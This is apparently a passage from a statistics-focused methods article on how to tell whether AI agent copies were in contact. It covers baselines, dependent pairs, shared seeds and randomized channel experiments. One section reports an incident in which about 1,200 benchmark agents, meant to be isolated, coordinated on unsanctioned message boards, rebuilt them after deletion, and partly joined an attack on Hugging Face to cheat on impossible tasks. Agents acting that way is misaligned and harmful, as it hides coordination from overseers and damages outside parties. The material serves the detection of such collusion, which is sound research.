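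Logs are often incomplete. If only one copy's answer was saved, that answer has the same probability with or without copying, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pair adds no evidence. If the log shows that two answers matched but not what they were, the ratio under full copying is 1/0.54 = 1.9, whichever answer it was. Both results hold only if the missing data is unrelated to the answers. A monitoring program might save every case where two copies agreed but only half of the cases where they differed. Isolated copies with a true agreement rate of 54% would then appear to agree 70% of the time. Passing the isolated runs through the same program would raise the baseline to 70% too.

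### Pairs that share an agent

The formulas so far assume independent pairs, but pairs within a group of agents share members, as the pairs of isolated runs did. Each group of five forms ten pairs, so 40 groups give 400 pairs. If these were independent, the standard error for the three-answer question would be 2.5 percentage points, and an excess of 6 points over a known baseline would have a z of 2.4. Because the pairs share members, the correct standard error is 3.9 points even if no agent had contact with any other, which lowers z to 1.5.

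Political scientists ran into this problem in data on pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) derived a standard error that allows for pairs that share a member. In their simulations with 20 to 150 units (countries, not pairs), methods that ignored the overlap grossly understated the error. Their own estimate became reliable at about 50 to 100 units.

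Another solution is to resample the models rather than the pairs. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs from only 38 models. To get an interval for their main correlation, they drew 38 models at random with replacement, formed every pair except those of a model with itself, and recalculated the correlation. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. In 300 simulations with no real association, the interval wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, within the intended 5%.

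They also give a formula for the error of an average over pairs, in which the part due to individual models shrinks with the number of models:

variance = 4 × (variance between models) / M + (remaining variance) / (number of pairs)

where M is the number of models. They attribute between 61% and 85% of the variation in shared errors to the models. At 70%, the 703 pairs would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

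Resampling single agents is not enough if agents in a group may have influenced one another. Hounyo, Lin and Song (2026), in *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes*, extend the theory for pairs to units that are themselves dependent, where the strength of the dependence is a function of geographic distance. When agents work in separate groups, a simpler method is to draw whole groups with replacement, keep all the pairs within each, and recalculate the average excess each time. If one message led all five members of a group to the same answer, the group's ten matches enter or leave the sample together. When the baseline is estimated from isolated runs, each repetition should also redraw those runs.

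### Many prompts and many pairs

Testing 100 prompts at the 5% level will produce about five false positives if no agents had contact. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05%. At this stricter threshold, detecting even perfect copying on a single prompt would take 13 pairs, all in agreement, instead of 5 at a baseline of 54%, and 92 instead of 36 at a baseline of 92%.

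Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and detects more. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results, whereas Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive.

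Kuai and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 153 pairs formed by their 18 models. The tenth-strongest link in joint failures, between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, had a p-value of 0.002 before adjustment and 0.013 after it. A Bonferroni correction for 153 tests would have raised the p-value to 0.33. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for pairs that deserve a closer look, but a claim that a particular pair is linked needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

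A very strong link remains after correcting for the number of pairs compared. In a 2008 amateur radio exam, Richmond and Roehner found three candidates at one centre with almost identical scores and overlaps. Overlaps that high were eight orders of magnitude more frequent than predicted by a normal curve fitted to the other pairs. They estimated the correction at four orders of magnitude, which left an excess of four. The figure of eight is rough because a fitted curve is unreliable that far into its tail.

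To find out only whether the agents had contact, the investigator can average the excess over all prompts and run a single test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Testing each prompt separately makes sense when the aim is to find which prompts the contact affected.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Corrections work only if the investigator counts every test, including those left out of the final report. Suppose 20 pairs of agents with no contact answer each of 20 prompts, and every prompt has a baseline of 54%. On the three prompts with the most agreement, pairs will agree about 70% of the time by chance alone. Someone who presented only those prompts would have 60 pairs, a z of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.005.

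The choice of statistic gives researchers the same freedom. Kuai and colleagues' index of joint failure has an exponent that sets how much extra weight easy questions get. They tried six exponents and measured how well the index predicted which models' answers a judge would wrongly approve. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.29 with no extra weight and 0.51 with an exponent of 1. On a set of mathematics problems, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.44 and was significant only with an exponent of 1, which they use for their main results. The p-value of 0.024 for the mathematics problems is not corrected for the six exponents tried, and a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.14.

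The choice of control variables can matter as much. Tieman and Markou found a correlation of −0.04 between differences in writing and shared errors when they controlled only for the gap in ability between two models, and −0.15 when they also controlled for the pair's average ability. They give reasons for preferring the second, but an investigator who hadn't planned the analysis in advance could choose either.

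The usual safeguard is to make these choices on data set aside beforehand, as with the rule for sameness, and then test the rest once. When Kuai and colleagues combined the verdicts of several model judges, they set the weights on 500 questions and measured accuracy on another 500. If there are too few data to divide, the investigator can apply the same selection in the null model. In the example with 20 prompts, the investigator would keep only the three prompts with the most agreement from each simulated set of isolated answers. Their average agreement would be about 70%, the same as for the suspected agents, so the apparent excess would disappear.

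## Does agreement above the baseline show that the copies were in contact?

Agreement far above the baseline shows that at least one assumption of the null model for isolated copies is false, but not which one. The model assumes that the suspected copies had the same answer probabilities as the reruns, that nothing outside the copies linked their draws, and that no copy's output reached another. Contact would violate the last assumption, but a failure of either of the others could also explain the excess agreement.

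The size of the excess does not identify the cause either. On the three-answer question, where the baseline is 54%, copying in 20% of cases raises agreement to 63.2%, and the shared hint in the earlier example raised it to 63.5%. Agreement is also 63.2% if a server answers 20% of repeated requests with a stored reply. An observed rate of 63% is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it does not favor any of them. Telling them apart requires other evidence or an experiment that changes one possible cause at a time.

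### Instructions and focal answers

The naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues shows how much agreement can change without contact. The researchers gave 16 models the same 12 requests under three sets of instructions. One set asked only for a valid answer. The other two said that another language model was answering the same request at the same time, and promised a reward, one for matching its answer and the other for differing from it. The models gave 28,800 replies, each in a separate query. The researchers also recruited 301 people, who each answered all 12 requests under one set of instructions.

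| Agreement rate | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model (average) | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two copies of one model (range across models) | 27–92% | 39–92% | 11–93% |
| Two different models (average) | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Focal answers explain much of the rise in agreement when models were rewarded for matching. The share of 1s among the numbers that models gave rose from 5.8% with no incentive to 78.8% with the reward. The chance that two replies picked at random from all the models would both be 1 therefore rose from 0.3% to 62%. The letter E, the most common in English text, went from the fifth most common letter given to half of all letter replies.

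Copies of DeepSeek-70B agreed 37% of the time with no incentive and 74% of the time with a reward for matching. An investigator who took the baseline from neutral prompts would mistake this increase for a sign of contact. If an operator promised such a reward to ten pairs of isolated copies, a test at the 5% level against the neutral baseline would find a significant excess about three-quarters of the time. The chance-corrected score would average 0.59, as if copy 2 had repeated copy 1's answer in 59% of cases.

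A neutral baseline can also be too high. For Claude Sonnet 4, agreement fell from 89% to 79% when matching was rewarded. If, with that reward, copy 2 repeated copy 1's answer in 40% of cases, agreement would rise only to 87%. The contact would go unnoticed because agreement would be below the neutral baseline of 89%. The isolated reruns therefore need the same incentives as the suspected agents.

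Reruns used to set the baseline also need the same information about who else is answering. In a variation of the experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy. On average, agreement rose by 1.7 points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing, and neither change was statistically significant. But models that do not reason before they answer became substantially better at differing. For these models, reruns without this information would set the baseline too high.

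An agent's reasoning about what another agent will choose is not evidence of contact either. Ballestero and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning behind the replies. Predictions of others' picks and searches for a uniquely prominent answer became 68 percentage points more common when models were rewarded for matching, although no model could see another's reply.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a blog post, describes a smaller test without a neutral baseline. Its author gave five models from different companies 75 short prompts and told them they would earn a point for each other model whose answer matched theirs. About 43% of the pairs of answers matched. All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. A commenter objected that the matches came from shared bias, not reasoning about the other players. In reply, the author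 quoted Claude's reasoning, which included a search for a "Schelling point" (another name for a focal answer). The author agreed, however, that a run without the scoring rules would be a useful baseline.

The figures for different models in the table suggest that both were partly right. Common preferences alone produced 37% agreement, and the incentive to match added 16 percentage points. The proportions could be quite different for the prompts in the blog post, many of which were much vaguer.

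Adding a control also changed the interpretation of an earlier benchmark for coordination between instances. Its developers had found that reasoning began to help Llama models coordinate at about 70 billion parameters. *Research update* reports that once they added a control, models using reasoning beat it only at about 405 billion parameters. Between those sizes, models did better with reasoning than without it, but no better than the control. Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored slightly above the control, but the difference was not statistically significant.

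### Shared causes that a log may not record

A shared cause that the investigator does not know about will look like contact. Suppose a company is testing two versions of a system prompt and gives every agent in a team the same version. Agents on the same team will agree more often than agents from different teams, even if none of them communicate. A model update halfway through the week, or a search tool that returns different results in different regions, can have the same effect.

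If the investigator can find out which version each team had, they can control for it by comparing partners with agents from other teams that had the same version. If not, answers from before the agents could communicate may help. If, for example, partners agree 63% of the time on a question they answered before any channel opened, and isolated reruns agree 54% of the time, messages cannot explain the excess. Some other cause must link the partners, and it may still affect their answers later. An excess that appears only after the channel opens is better evidence of contact, although something else may have changed at the same time.

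Feedback can be a shared cause or a form of contact, depending on where it comes from. Two coding agents that receive the same "disk full" error may both delete old files without either influencing the other. But if agent 2 gets an error because agent 1 renamed a function, agent 2 is responding to agent 1's output, even though it hasn't read a message from agent 1. In Riedl's guessing game, the feedback to each agent depended on all ten guesses. Giving isolated copies the recorded feedback includes its effect in the baseline. This is appropriate for the disk error, but for the renamed function it would hide agent 1's influence.

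Some systems cache the reply to a request and return it when the same request comes in again, so two identical replies may come from a single run of the model. Separate runs rarely match word for word over a long text. A long exact match therefore points to a cache, a shared seed or copying, rather than to shared preferences alone. To test for caching, the investigator can check whether the server's records show one run or two, and repeat the requests with the cache turned off.

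### Shared random seeds

A shared seed can raise agreement from 54% to 100%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues explain how this happens with a common sampling method, which is standard in the software library PyTorch. For each possible next token, the sampler draws a random number from a fixed distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total.

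| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Random number (example) | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Total | −0.16 | 0.29 | −1.80 |

Here the sampler picks B. A second copy with the same seed and the same prompt draws the same three random numbers, so it also picks B.

A shared seed can raise agreement even when the prompts differ. Suppose copy 1 answers A with probability 0.7 and copy 2, which has slightly different instructions, answers A with probability 0.6. Both otherwise answer B. With separate seeds, they agree in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with this kind of sampler and a shared seed, two models choosing between two tokens disagree at a rate equal to the difference between their probabilities of choosing a given token. The copies in the example would disagree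 in 0.7 − 0.6 = 10% of cases and agree in 90%.

The effect also appears in longer replies and between nearly identical models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues asked several versions of Llama 500 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o choose the better of each pair of replies. When the 8-billion-parameter model and a slightly compressed version of it shared seeds, GPT-4o declared 24% more ties between them. In tests with right and wrong answers, sharing seeds made almost no difference to pairs of very different models.

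Investigators can introduce a shared seed by accident. Suppose a program runs copy 1's context 50 times with seeds 1 to 50, then does the same for copy 2's context. If the investigator compares the runs that used the same seed, the baseline for the two-option example will be 90% instead of 54%. Giving every run its own seed prevents this. If the suspected agents may have shared a seed, rerunning them with separate seeds and the same channels will show whether the excess agreement remains.

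### Baselines from runs that were not isolated

The reruns used to measure the baseline may themselves have been in contact. On the three-answer question, copying in 20% of cases produces an excess of 9.2 points. If half the pairs of reruns also copy at that rate, the baseline rises from 54% to 58.6% and the excess falls to 4.6 points, and if all of them do, the excess disappears.

Leftover files can distort the baseline more, because every rerun may read the same one. Suppose an original agent left a file recommending A, and each rerun follows it 60% of the time and otherwise answers independently. The reruns then answer A 88% of the time and agree with one another 78% of the time. The suspected agents would seem to agree less than expected by chance, and more reruns would not correct the error.

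An investigator can test for contact by putting a different random word in each rerun's context and searching the other reruns' outputs for it. If a word turns up in the wrong run, information has passed between the runs, but finding no such words does not rule out contact. The investigator can also launch some reruns together and others on separate machines days apart. If those launched together agree more often, the cause may be contact, or it may be the same numerical rounding or model version.

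In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Treating these runs as independent samples of the model's behaviour would have badly contaminated the baseline.

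### Influence or a shared disposition?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were certainly in contact, but it is harder to tell how much of their similar behaviour the contact caused. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. They may have joined because of what they read. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model, and most had similar tasks and the same reason to look for a way to cheat, since many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve as intended.

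The agents seem to have set up message boards partly because they shared a tendency to do so. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. OpenAI says that it erased the messages on an earlier board on July 6, and by July 8 agents had created new ones. The agent that started the main board did not know about another that was already about five hours old, so although messages can explain why other agents joined a board, they don't explain why these two each decided to start one.

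METR traced one convention, the personal mailbox, in more detail. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same and described the idea as new in its reasoning. METR believes this agent reinvented the mailbox without having seen the first one. Later on July 10, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox, described it as a new convention and copied it. Counting mailboxes would not have distinguished the reinvention from the copying. METR could tell them apart because it had the agents' reasoning and a record of what they read. These attributions are provisional, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts and expects that some of their errors remain.

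The agents could also misjudge whether agreement came from contact. When messages from others began to appear on the main board, the agent that had started it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR's account suggests that this agent's messages had inspired the others.

In the same incident, a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on July 12. This looked coordinated, but METR found no discussion of a shared deadline and thinks an external process probably ended the runs.

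The most useful comparison would be with isolated reruns of the same model on the same tasks. They would show how often an agent starts a message board, invents mailboxes or attacks an outside company without prompting from other agents. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The next best comparison would be with agents that never found the board. However, most of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts came from a search for agents that had used it, and the rest from a search for signs of the attack. Even with transcripts from agents that never found the board, a simple comparison would be misleading, because the agents that did find it had usually received impossible tasks. Some tasks went to several agents, so an investigator could compare those that found the board with those that did not, among agents with the same task and a similar budget.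 This would remove the effect of the task, but not of other differences, such as how widely each agent searched.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists collusion between instances among the questions that an outside investigation should answer. It also reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the investigators had six days at OpenAI.

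### Contact without excess agreement

Contact can also lower agreement if copies use it to divide their work. The agents on the message board split their work into what they called lanes, partly to avoid duplicating effort. An investigator who looks only for excess agreement will miss this kind of contact.

A two-sided test can detect agreement either above or below the baseline. Suppose 40 of 100 independent pairs agree on the three-answer question, where the baseline is 54%. The test statistic is −2.8. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.005, while a one-sided test for excess agreement gives 0.998, which could be misread as ruling out any link. The two-sided test is less sensitive to excess agreement, so at the 5% level an investigator needs about 27% more pairs to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given excess. The investigator must choose the test before seeing the data, because picking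 the direction afterwards doubles the false-positive rate.

Agreement below the baseline does not prove contact either, because different instructions also lower agreement. Ballestero and colleagues compared copies told to differ from another player with copies of the same model told to pick at random from a list. Copies from different sets agreed only 4% of the time, less often than copies within either set, even though all the copies were isolated.

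Isolated copies with identical contexts cannot agree less often than uniform guessers would. Two such copies choosing between two files must pick the same one in at least half of cases. If they do so in only 10% of a large number of cases, either something links their draws or their contexts differ in a way the investigator has missed, such as having different identification numbers.

One copy's answer can depend entirely on another's while the two still agree exactly as often as the baseline predicts. Suppose copy 1 answers A, B or C with equal probability. Copy 2 reads the answer and replies A to A, C to B, and B to C. The two agree one time in three, as isolated copies would. Counting how often each combination of answers occurs reveals the dependence. Isolated copies would produce each of the nine combinations about 11% of the time, whereas these copies produce three of them about 33%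 of the time each and the other six never.

Some models agree with themselves so often that contact between copies could barely raise the rate. Gemma3-27B agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time under all three sets of instructions, so even perfect copying could raise agreement by only 7 or 8 percentage points.

### Opening a channel at random

The most direct way to test whether a channel affects agreement is to randomly choose which groups have it open and which have it closed. Unknown hints, model updates and shared preferences then affect both sets of groups equally on average, so a difference in agreement larger than chance would produce is evidence that the channel caused it.

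The two conditions should differ as little as possible, as they did when Abrahamsson and colleagues used a private store and left the prompts and commands unchanged. An investigator can add a third condition in which agents receive messages from a copy in another group working on the same task. If partners agree more often only when they receive each other's messages, the content of those messages explains the extra agreement. If they agree just as often when the messages come from other groups, the extra text or a common suggestion may be responsible.

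The investigator can use a permutation test without assuming that the labels are exchangeable, because random assignment makes them so. With five open groups and five closed ones, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. If every open group shows more agreement than every closed group, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. As in the earlier examples, the investigator has to shuffle the labels among whole groups, not single agents.

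The comparison should count every group in the condition it was randomly assigned to, whether or not its agents used the channel. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents that found the board were not typical. Including non-users dilutes the effect, but the investigator can correct for this by dividing the difference in agreement by the share of open groups that used the channel. If open groups agree 57% of the time and closed groups 54%, and 30% of the open groups used the channel, the effect among users is about 3/0.3 = 10 percentage points. This assumes that an open channel does not affect groups that do not use it.

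Switching a channel on and off within a run is less reliable, because an agent that read a message in round 3 may still follow it in round 10, after the channel has closed. The closed rounds will then resemble the open ones, and the comparison will underestimate the channel's effect. Keeping the channel either open or closed for a whole run avoids this. So does opening each group's channel at a randomly chosen time and comparing the groups that already have it with those still waiting.

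Such an experiment can take many runs. If copy 2 repeats copy 1's answer 20% of the time on the three-answer question, the investigator needs about 350 pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Choosing copy 1's answer at random requires far fewer pairs. The investigator privately instructs copy 1 to answer A in a random half of the pairs and C in the other half, then counts how often copy 2 answers C. If nothing links the copies, copy 2 answers C 10% of the time in both halves. If copy 2 repeats copy 1's answer 20% of the time, it answers C in 28% of the pairs where copy 1 answered C and 8% of the pairs where copy 1 answered A. About 50 pairs in each half give the same 80% chance of detecting this difference.

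This design also works when isolated copies nearly always agree. Suppose the model answers A 96% of the time and B and C 2% each, which gives a baseline of 92%. Detecting a copying rate of 20% from the agreement rate takes about 1,700 pairs. With planted answers, it takes about 40 pairs in each half, because an isolated copy rarely gives C. A two-sided version can also detect copies that avoid each other's answers. The investigator does not need to know which path the answer took.

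Copies may adopt planted answers more or less often than natural ones. A model may reject an answer that it would never have produced itself, or give it more weight because it is surprising. The planted answer should therefore be one that the model sometimes gives on its own.

Neither experiment can determine whether copies were in contact during a past incident, because nobody assigned the channels at random. Repeating the task with random assignment shows how contact can affect agreement under similar conditions. Determining whether contact happened in the original runs still requires records of what each agent wrote and read.
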